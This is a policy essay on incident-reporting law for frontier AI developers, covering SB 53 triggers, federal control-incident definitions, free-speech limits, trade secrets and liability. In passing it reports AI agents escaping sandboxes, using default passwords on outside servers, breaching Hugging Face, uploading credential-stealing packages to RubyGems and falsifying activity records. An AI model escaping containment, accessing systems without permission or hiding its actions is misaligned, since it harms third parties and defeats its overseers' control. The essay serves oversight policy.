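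SB 53 requires an event report only if the incident involves a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. If a smaller Claude model escaped and killed someone, Anthropic might therefore not have to report it to California, even if a larger model makes Anthropic a frontier developer. The Hugging Face breach may also fall outside the requirement, because public data do not confirm whether OpenAI's research model exceeded the threshold, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*.

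A legislature could keep lowering the threshold, but the rule would soon cover universities and small firms that train less efficiently. Officials could instead test what each model can do, as the NSA does for the federal government's voluntary testing scheme. These tests measure danger more directly, but they require a finished model, and agents can escape during training.

The law could also regulate the company instead of the model. LawAI proposes requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, whether released, internal or still in training. Developers would then not have to count the computing operations used to train a model before deciding whether to report.

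This only partly solves the problem, because SB 53 also uses the 10^26 threshold to define a frontier developer. A company that built a frontier model without crossing the threshold would have no duty under the law. A law could instead define developers by their annual spending on AI research and computing. Auditors can check that figure, and it would cover a well-funded start-up with few sales, but it would still miss a small firm that cheaply modified someone else's model.

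None of these options is perfect, but choosing among them is an ordinary drafting problem, which California can take up each year when it reviews its definitions.

### One harmless escape under three kinds of trigger

In a hypothetical case, a developer is testing whether an agent can repair faulty software inside a sealed copy of a company's network. On Tuesday night, the agent reaches the internet through a connection that staff forgot to close. It logs in to a university's server with the default password, looks for a solution, finds none and returns to its task without copying or changing anything on the server. Staff read the logs on Friday and close the connection.

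Whether the developer must report this depends on the kind of trigger.

| Trigger | What the developer must decide | Is a report due? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Whether the agent injured anyone or did serious damage | No |
| The developer's judgment | Whether the escape shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | It depends who decides |
| Observable acts | Whether the agent entered a computer system without permission | Yes |

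A reporting trigger based on harm is the easiest to apply, because the company can usually tell quickly whether harm occurred, and a court can check its answer. But whether the government hears about a containment failure then depends on luck. If an AI agent gets out through an open connection and harms no one, the company doesn't have to report it, even if the agent could have used the same connection to reach a hospital's systems.

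If the trigger depends on the developer's judgment, two sensible engineers could disagree about whether to report an event. For example, if an agent logged in to strangers' servers without instructions, one engineer might consider it plainly dangerous, while the other might blame a forgotten connection that staff have now closed. A regulator could hardly prove that a company that followed the second engineer had broken the law. SB 53's deception category depends on this kind of judgment, which LawAI argues a developer "cannot make with confidence".

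A reporting trigger based on observable acts does not require predictions. For example, logs can show that an AI agent entered a university's server, and the university can confirm that it never gave permission. The main difficulty is that lawmakers must list the acts in advance, and a new kind of agent may do something that isn't on the list.

Observable acts can also be ambiguous. If the agent had used the open connection only to read a public web page, some people would say that it got around its developer's controls, and others would say that there was no control to get around. The law would have to specify whether an unwritten limit counts as a control.

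### The federal definition of a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as a significant uninstructed action that compromises "explicit or implicit" limits set by the operator. The agent in the example had no instruction to leave a sealed network, so its escape would probably count as a control incident even if the agent had only read a web page.

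The definition covers more than hacking, since an agent could also cause a control incident by moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without authorisation. A control incident is identified by its source, which is an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident is identified by its target, which is a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as the Hugging Face breach was.

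An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies do not treat that as the primary cause of a control incident. Hoefer points out that such an attack and an agent's own escape are very different events but can produce similar headlines.

The distinction is useful for engineers, who need different fixes for the two problems. It would work less well as a legal trigger, because a company would have to find out why an agent acted before it knew whether it had to report. The White House's October directive avoids this difficulty by covering incidents of all kinds, which makes it very vague.

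The word "significant" is also hard to apply. NIST, NSA and CISA advise each company to set its own severity criteria, and they leave a common scoring system to future work. Two developers could therefore rate the same escape differently.

Even "near miss" has more than one meaning. Wei and Heim use it for any event that could have caused harm but did not, which would include the agent's visit to the university server. Under the federal guidance, that visit is an incident, and a near miss would be an attempted escape that the barrier stopped. If a law required companies to report near misses without defining the term, two companies could report different kinds of events.

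These gaps matter less in voluntary guidance, which is meant to help companies prepare. Hoefer reports that the guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and a reconstruction of what the agents did. A company that followed this advice would have most of the material for a good report, whatever definition a legislature later chose.

### Proposals for a wider trigger in California

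LawAI would rewrite SB 53's definition around observable acts. A company would have to report four kinds of event even if they caused no harm:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights of an unreleased model, changes them or copies them out.
- A model circumvents its developer's controls.
- A model carries out a cyberattack by itself.
- A model damages or disrupts critical infrastructure.

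Companies would also have to report a single death, serious injury or case of substantial property damage if a model materially contributed to it through one of the law's catastrophic risks or through automated AI research. Harm currently counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The breach of Hugging Face would clearly have met this definition. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal server, which the company discovered six days before the breach began, very probably would have met it too.

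The second category could produce far too many reports, because agents may often get around small restrictions. Suppose a developer runs a million test tasks a week and an agent bypasses some restriction in one of every 10,000. The developer would have to file 100 reports a week, or 5,200 a year, about nine times the number of phone reports the NRC expects each year from all the companies required to make them.

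A legislature could base reporting duties on the severity of an event. It could require an immediate report when an agent reaches an outside system or disables monitoring, and a quarterly count of less severe events. Drug companies already report this way, with alerts for severe events and periodic reports for the rest.

Herbosch's LawAI essay on the EU's AI Act suggests signs of severity that a company could observe. They include whether AI agents got past the controls isolating them from the internet, how many agents took part, and whether they falsified records of their activity.

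To catch what the list misses, LawAI would add near misses and any other incident the developer considers important for public safety, public health or national security. It argues that this creates little legal uncertainty, because the test is the developer's own opinion. That is true, but it also makes the duty hard to enforce, since the state would have to prove what the company believed. Internal emails might sometimes prove it, but otherwise this clause would mostly bring in reports from companies willing to file them anyway.

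LawAI proposes a stronger safeguard, which would let California's Office of Emergency Services add new categories by regulation. The office could also compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate specific questions, and warn other developers about a shared weakness. Large developers would send the state a risk report every quarter, and an update within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the last reported level.

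In California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, Governor Newsom asked for recommendations on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and to cover the incidents that large developers had recently reported. Starting from known incidents lets drafters test their wording against them, but the resulting definition may fit the incidents of 2026 and miss later ones.

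The recommendations, released on November 18, would expand incident reporting, require independent testing during and after training, and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

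Zaheed Kara's September brief for GovAI also favours a wider trigger for reporting. It would require independent investigations of serious enough cases and make developers plan fixes and have them checked. Separating the duty to report from the duty to investigate makes a wide trigger less burdensome, because a company could describe a minor escape in a paragraph and only a serious one would lead to months of work.

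### What nine industries suggest

Wei and Heim have made the most systematic attempt to learn from other industries' reporting triggers. They used earlier articles to choose nine US industries with well-established reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They reviewed the research on each, selected reporting systems and sorted them by features such as who reports and whether harm must have occurred. They then looked for common or successful practices.

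Wei and Heim's comparison of reporting systems in nine industries is good at finding options, but it can't show which ones improve safety. They chose the systems deliberately instead of sampling them, and all nine industries already had robust reporting. A practice could be common among them because it works or because one agency copied another.

Wei and Heim's findings on near misses support requiring reports of more than actual harm. They cite a healthcare estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. At that ratio, a rule limited to actual harm would capture about one in 300 of the events that engineers could learn from. They also cite evidence that reducing near misses can reduce harmful events.

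A wide trigger could overwhelm an agency. With up to 300 near misses for each harmful event, ten harmful events a year would come with up to 3,000 near misses. Most near-miss systems in Wei and Heim's study are voluntary, though they think mandatory ones are possible. They describe a consensus that companies and workers should not be punished for reporting a near miss themselves.

Wei and Heim conclude that a definition of a reportable event should capture most new hazards without overwhelming the reporting system. They say a regulator could invite reports of anything worrying, list types of incident, or set thresholds based on outcomes, a system's behaviour or broken procedures. The nuclear rules combine several of these approaches, since a plant must report both an automatic shutdown and a departure from its approved limits. Wei and Heim don't say which approach would suit AI, and they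 call for more research.

### Noticing the event

A developer cannot report an event that nobody has noticed, even if reportable events are perfectly defined. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip its model had sent to the Philadelphia police, and the delay was not caused by staff being unsure whether to call it an incident.

A duty to report the incidents a company discovers can discourage it from looking for them. LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgment, but a regulator can examine a company's monitoring without waiting for an incident.

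People outside the company can notice incidents it misses. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation authorities receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of these reports come through one central system, but at least ten other systems contribute. Reports of AI incidents will be harder to collect this way, because a pilot knows that a bird hit the plane, while the owner of a hacked server may not know whether the intruder was a person or an agent.

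GovAI's brief recommends more reliable ways to attribute agents to their developers. If investigators could trace an agent's traffic to the company running it, a victim's complaint could reach the developer in hours instead of days. Such tracing might have saved that time after the Hugging Face breach.

Victims also need to know whom to tell. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. The US chemical industry partly addresses this with the National Response Center, a single hotline that passes each report to the right authority, but AI has no equivalent.

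### The older industries also rely on judgment

Critics of this explanation can reply that the four older industries have never had precise reporting triggers either. A food company must judge whether there is a "reasonable probability" of serious harm, and a nuclear plant operator must judge whether the control room has lost a "significant" portion of its indicators. The NRC has also revised its reporting rules several times since 1980. If Congress had waited for a precise definition of a dangerous chemical, companies might still not have to notify the EPA of substantial risks.

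That history shows that a law can pass without an exact definition. But some of the judgments those rules require are easier to check than others. The NRC has inspectors on site and a written description of how each plant should run, so it can check a company's judgment. The EPA usually can't, and DuPont withheld its findings about PFOA from the agency for 20 years. AI regulators are currently much closer to the EPA's position.

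Vague triggers have also caused trouble in practice. Wei and Heim write that when federal rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers and argued that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems that investigators had identified.

In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch's essay for LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, since the AI Act's term "serious harm to property" seems to mean damage to physical objects.

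Unclear triggers can also produce too many reports, because a cautious company files whenever it is in doubt. Jarow and colleagues at the FDA found that only 14% of the urgent reports they examined from cancer-drug trials were informative (*The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, 2016). The agency had clarified its rule several years earlier to reduce uninformative reports.

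Another reply is that governments can register developers before writing detailed rules, as Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University who advised on California's November recommendations, has argued. A registry only lists who is building advanced models and whom to call, so governments can create one without defining an incident. New York and Illinois will each have one from January 2027. Officials could then question registered developers about recent failures and use the answers to write a better reporting trigger. Until they do, a registered company has no new duty to report an escape.

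Singer, Bateman and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait leave the public exposed. Incident reports are unusual in easing this dilemma, because even a mediocre definition of a reportable event produces reports that help improve it. This favours starting with a short list of observable acts that an agency can extend, which is roughly what LawAI proposes.

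The difficulty of defining an incident therefore explains some of the confusion in the present laws better than it explains why they require so little. California's legislators already had broader wording for SB 53 in 2025 but narrowed it in response to the bill's opponents.

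## Free speech, secrecy and fear of liability

The fourth explanation for the gap is that compelled disclosure faces three barriers. The Constitution limits what the government can force a company to say, a full report may reveal trade secrets or dangerous technical details, and a frank report can help people sue the company. So even if an incident were precisely defined, a court might rule that the government can't make AI developers report it, and developers would still have reasons to write as little as possible.

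Drug, chemical and nuclear companies also have free-speech rights, secrets to protect and reason to fear liability, but they still have to report. These factors can therefore explain AI developers' lighter reporting duties only if at least one of them is a greater obstacle to reporting in AI than in those industries.

### When a required report counts as compelled speech

The First Amendment stops the government from forcing people or companies to speak, as well as from silencing them. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply to laws that compel speech.

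| Test | What it applies to | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary | Hard to predict |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

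The *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer. He advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention those costs. Courts then applied the test to most factual disclosures required of businesses.

The Supreme Court made the test harder to meet in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required some crisis pregnancy centres, which try to dissuade women from having abortions, to post a notice about state services that included abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is not an "uncontroversial" topic. Since then, companies have argued that even a factual disclosure can be too controversial to require. Courts have blocked cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, which forms in fried food, because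 scientists disagree about the risk. Experts also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so a developer could make the same argument.

The closest precedent for an AI safety report is probably *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. California had required large social media companies to report to its attorney general twice a year. They had to state whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and four other categories of content, and how many posts they had acted on.

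A trial judge accepted these reports as factual disclosures, but the appeals court disagreed. It reasoned that a company explaining what it counts as hate speech is giving its opinion on a political question, so the reports were not commercial speech. California did not argue that the law could survive strict scrutiny.

California had also argued that companies only had to describe their existing policies. The judges called this "immaterial or at least non-dispositive". SB 53's summaries of risk from internal use likewise cover only assessments that a company has already made. Keeping the summaries confidential might not protect the law. In another case that Sokhansanj and Arnold describe, the same court blocked a requirement for online services to report on risks to children, even though the state would have kept those reports confidential.

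### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The courts are now applying these precedents to AI developers. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as its sources and whether it includes personal information. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, while OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training disclosure law while xAI's case against it continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Bernal treated the required summaries of training data as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He was inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the more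 lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertisements. He found that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually argues for broader speech rights, told the court that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, and developers must comply in the meantime.

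### Why drug and chemical reports survive

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. Most reports in the older industries fit this advice. A drug company reports the patient's age, the dose and the outcome, and a chemical plant reports the weight of chlorine that escaped. Each reports to an agency that needs these facts to do its job, and no court seems to have struck down either duty on free-speech grounds.

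The rules for glyphosate show the difference between a report and a public statement. California can't make sellers print a cancer warning they dispute, but federal law requires pesticide makers to send the EPA factual information about harmful effects.

Some reports required in the older industries depend on judgment. A drug sponsor, for example, must decide whether its drug may have caused a death. But a report is not an admission, so the sponsor does not have to declare that its drug is dangerous.

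SB 53 requires developers to report the date of an incident and a plain account of what happened, which are facts. A developer's risk assessments, and its reasons for thinking that a model's deception raised the risk of catastrophe, are closer to opinion. A reporting duty triggered by observable acts, such as an agent entering someone else's server, would therefore be easier to apply and to defend in court.

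The First Amendment is a real threat to laws that make developers publish their views on risk, but a much weaker objection to laws that require confidential event reports. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, warns that if the courts accept xAI's broadest arguments, the same logic could limit financial, environmental and health disclosures.

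### Trade secrets

xAI also argues that AB 2013 takes its property without compensation. Trade secrets can count as property under the Constitution, and xAI told the appeals court that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Bernal had a similar complaint about xAI's case, which he said relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

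The main precedent comes from the chemical industry. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the EPA's using and publishing its safety data. The Supreme Court held that the company might be owed compensation for data it had submitted while the law promised secrecy, but not for data it submitted later, when it knew that the EPA could disclose them. xAI's claim against AB 2013 is somewhat stronger than a challenge to a new reporting duty would be, because AB 2013 covers models released before the law existed.

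Besides training data, developers also protect research details that could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it believed the details could speed up other developers.

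That concern may be sincere, since faster progress at rival companies could leave everyone less time to make models safe. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader can't tell which reason mattered more. But METR saw the evidence, so keeping it from the public didn't prevent an outside review. A government agency could review such evidence in the same way, except that the company could not choose its reviewer.

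Drug and chemical law already works like this. The company must give the agency the full information, and separate rules decide what the public sees:

- **Drugs.** The FDA normally keeps an application secret until it approves the drug, unless the company has already announced it. It then publishes a summary of the evidence on safety and effectiveness, but not the manufacturing method.
- **Chemicals.** A company can ask the EPA to keep commercial information confidential, but it must justify most requests, and the protection generally lasts ten years unless the company justifies it again. Health and safety studies get little protection, so neighbours can read about a chemical's toxicity without learning how to make it.
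- **Officials.** A federal employee who illegally discloses a company's trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year and must lose the job.

California legislators took a similar approach. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal use, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Developers now give the state confidential summaries of these assessments instead.

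When reports are confidential, outsiders can't check whether the agency acts on them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the public may never see the incident reports that companies file, and that SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a problem. An evaluator that depends on developers for access and income may hesitate to tell the state what it has seen.

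### Details that could help an attacker

Some information would be dangerous to disclose even if no company had a commercial interest in keeping it secret. A report on how an AI agent escaped might include a working method of attack, and a report on a failed biosecurity test might include instructions for making a pathogen.

OpenAI and Anthropic faced this problem in late 2026 when they found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on December 5, they said that they had told the government and restricted access to the findings, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

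This case is evidence that dangerous information can be reported, because the companies told the government while keeping the details from the public. But they chose what to tell it, and no frontier AI law clearly required them to tell it anything. Such discoveries also may not stay secret. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume they will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and called for careful disclosure.

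A government office that collects such reports also becomes a target for hackers. In January 2024, hackers got into the online tool that chemical sites had used to report their stocks and security plans to the Department of Homeland Security. The department found no evidence that the hackers had copied the data, but warned companies that the hackers might have seen it. California's emergency office would need strong computer security before it could safely hold a description of every frontier developer's weak points.

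A reporting law can reduce this risk by requiring less detail at first. The company could initially report that an agent had escaped, which systems it had reached and whether the danger continued. Officials with the right clearance could then read the technical details at the company or over a secure link. The risk is a reason to design the reporting channel carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving the government uninformed.

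### How a report can become evidence

In a frank incident report, a company records what failed, when it found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that these facts could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

AI companies have good reason to expect lawsuits. In November 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups sued five of them to stop the development of new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A bill in Congress, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

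The law on who pays for the damage is also unsettled. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports few precedents on whether the developer or the customer is responsible for what an agent does, or on how careful a developer must be. A company's lawyers therefore can't easily predict how much an admission would cost and are likely to advise saying little.

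Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks have made this problem worse by arguing that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. Liability can make developers more careful, but it also gives them a reason to hide failures, and victims can't sue over failures they never learn about.

But silence doesn't remove the legal risk. During a lawsuit, the plaintiff can usually demand internal emails and question engineers under oath, and a jury may punish a company that hid what it knew. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that good safety records can reduce a responsible developer's liability. It cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner negligent because the boat carried no working radio, even though most tugs had none. A developer would likewise get limited help from showing that its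 rivals monitored their agents just as poorly.

Their argument draws on other industries, including research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that well-documented nuclear operators fare better. This evidence doesn't show that an AI company that reported an incident would face fewer claims. The argument also applies best to careful companies, since one that had ignored repeated warnings would still have a strong incentive to keep them out of a report.

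### What the law can promise to those who report

Legislators have found several ways to protect companies and workers that report, and most of them leave victims free to sue.

| Protection | Example | What the reporter may still face |
|---|---|---|
| A report is not an admission | Drug safety reports | Lawsuits that use the facts in the report |
| Nobody can use the report in a damages case | Railway accident reports | Lawsuits based on other evidence |
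| A lower penalty, or none | Aviation safety reports | Lawsuits by victims |
| A cap on total damages | Nuclear accidents | Claims up to the cap |

The EU's Code of Practice, like the drug rules, offers the weakest of these protections, which is that filing a report does not prove a violation. A victim could still rely on the report's root-cause analysis.

Congress has given railways stronger protection since 1910. They must report accidents, but nobody can use those reports in a lawsuit for damages. An injured passenger can still sue, call witnesses and obtain the train's records. Congress included a similar rule in the 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Legislators therefore know how to reduce fear of liability while still requiring reports.

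Aviation's confidential system goes further for individual workers. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude. The pilot sends NASA a report, and NASA removes the names and returns a dated slip as proof of filing. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it may still record a violation, but it will not fine or suspend the pilot if:

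- the pilot filed the report within ten days
- the mistake was not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the past five years

The protection doesn't cover accidents, which airlines must report separately and immediately. Aviation thus has a compulsory reporting system for serious events and a protected one for mistakes that officials would otherwise rarely hear about. AI companies could let their engineers report near misses in a similar way. But an engineer's report might identify the company and the model even without any names, whereas a pilot's usually describes a few minutes in one cockpit.

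### The White House's offer and the case against immunity

The White House task force threatened developers over late reports in October 2026, but at a closed meeting on November 12 its officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, attributes this account to an unnamed official, who said older enforcement standards for cyber incidents might have a "chilling effect" on information sharing. It is not entirely clear whom the advice would protect. Eastland describes it as an incentive for AI companies, while *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, mentions operators of critical infrastructure that have suffered attacks.

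In either case, federal agencies can hold back their own penalties, but they can't stop a state attorney general or a victim from suing. A company that reports also can't be sure how an agency will treat it after the twelve months end. Only Congress could give every developer the protection that railways have.

Full immunity would have serious disadvantages. If OpenAI had gained immunity by reporting the breach of Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had to bear the cost of an attack it did nothing to cause. Developers might also take more risks if a prompt report could free them from liability. And a company could file vague reports about every doubtful event to protect itself in case one turned out to be serious.

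Immunity is also a large concession to make for reports that the government can simply require. Chemical companies must report large releases, and according to the California State Senate's summary of SB 53, the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. But California can't easily punish a developer for leaving out a cause that only its engineers know about, so some protection may be worth offering in return for a complete report.

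The EPA's policy for companies that find their own violations is a useful model. The agency cancels most or all of the punitive part of a fine if a company discloses a violation within 21 days and corrects it. The company must still pay back any money it saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeated violations, those that cause serious harm, and those found through monitoring that the law already required. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that promptly reported an escape and fixed the cause. It could also preserve victims' claims and deny relief to a developer that had known about the problem for months.

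## The politics of requiring reports

The fifth explanation for the gap is political. Free-speech law, secrecy and liability affect how Congress should write a reporting law, but they don't prevent it from passing one. People who fear slower progress, losing ground to China or a patchwork of state laws have so far prevailed in Congress, and people who want rules disagree about which ones.

Congress could require frontier AI developers to report but hasn't. Political opposition helps explain this only if the opponents' reasons apply to reporting itself, or if reporting duties keep failing because legislators combine them with more controversial measures. The record since 2024 supports the second possibility better than the first.

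### The arguments against new rules

AI companies argue that safety rules slow research. Safety work takes engineers and processors that could otherwise improve models, and if better models bring better medicines, delay also harms the people who need them. OpenAI said its stronger safeguards in 2026 had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Small firms may suffer most. In a 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI wrote that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

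These are mainly costs of monitoring and security. A report costs much less, as the half-hour phone notifications from nuclear plants suggest. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that when Congress considered a broad AI bill in June 2026, the industry's complaints included its "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements".

The Trump administration and Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz stress competition with China. They argue that if only American developers slow down, a rival government will end up with the most capable models, and American safety rules won't apply to them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, expects persistent attacks from open-source models, many of them Chinese and only months behind the leaders, and says the United States will need "really superior models to fend them off".

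Competition with China is a weak argument against event reports, though a serious one against a long pause. Chinese network operators already have to report some cybersecurity incidents within four hours. A reporting duty could also help the United States compete, because the government could learn from the reports when a foreign intelligence service had copied an American model's weights.

The third argument is about consistency. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one standard for all 50 states. He warns that conflicting rules cost small businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, make a related point about the public, writing that the risks of AI "don't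 stop at state lines" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*).

Schruers's example of a conflict comes from online child safety, where some laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. Frontier AI reporting has no such conflict yet. California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definition of an incident, so a developer that prepared one report within 72 hours could send it to all three. The patchwork argument will get stronger if more states write their own definitions.

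### From SB 1047 to the failed moratorium

California's legislature passed a much stronger reporting duty in 2024, in SB 1047. Developers of the most expensive models would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, even if nobody had been hurt. Stolen weights, a model acting on its own or a critical failure of controls could each have counted as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe.

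The same bill would have made developers assess their models before release and keep the ability to shut them down. OpenAI and other large companies fought it, arguing that it would chill the AI economy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Newsom vetoed it that September. His main objections, which had little to do with reporting, were that the bill selected models by size and cost, ignored whether people used them in risky settings, and could create a "false sense of security". SB 53 revived the reporting duty a year later, but with a deadline of 15 days instead of three and a much narrower trigger.

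Opponents of state rules then tried to block them through Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without creating any federal safety duties in exchange. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again in November through the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

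Opponents of regulation have been able to block a federal reporting duty but not to remove the state ones.

### The executive order against state laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump tried to get around Congress with an executive order on a national AI policy. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome. After Commerce published its list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider adopting a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.

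The order did not specify what developers would report, or how soon. A strict standard could have filled the federal gap, but a loose one could have replaced the state duties with very little. The FCC's authority to set either would have been in doubt, because Congress gave it power over communications such as telephone, radio and cable services, not over the training of AI models. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

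A year later, no such federal standard was in force. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month as the order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned against.

Pressure from the White House may have worked better in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The White House called it "unfixable", and Fiefia withdrew it in early 2026. At the panel that Keith covered in December, he said he would bring it back.

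### What the bills of 2026 would require

Members of Congress produced several proposals in 2026 that would create a reporting duty. The table compares three of them with a draft by Anthropic.

| Proposal | What triggers a report | Recipient | Deadline | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (June 4) | A critical safety incident | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | 15 days | Blocks state laws on developing AI models for three years |
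| AI Incident Reporting Act, by the Republican Nathaniel Moran (June 25) | Attempts to evade control, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities and some near misses | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent | Leaves state reporting laws in place |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, by Obernolte and Trahan (July 23) | A critical safety incident, with a broader definition than the states use | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours | Bars new state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting |
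| Anthropic's draft (leaked October 16) | An imminent catastrophic risk that an outside evaluator finds | Commerce Department | 72 hours after the evaluation ends | Displaces some state AI laws |

The June draft was 269 pages long and also covered the workforce and cybersecurity. It would have required large developers to plan for risks before releasing a model and given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year through 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

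Obernolte and Trahan replaced that draft with the narrower FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that they cut the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and that three of the four triggers require no harm. The definitions in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) follow California's wording but cover theft of weights or loss of control even if no one is killed or injured.

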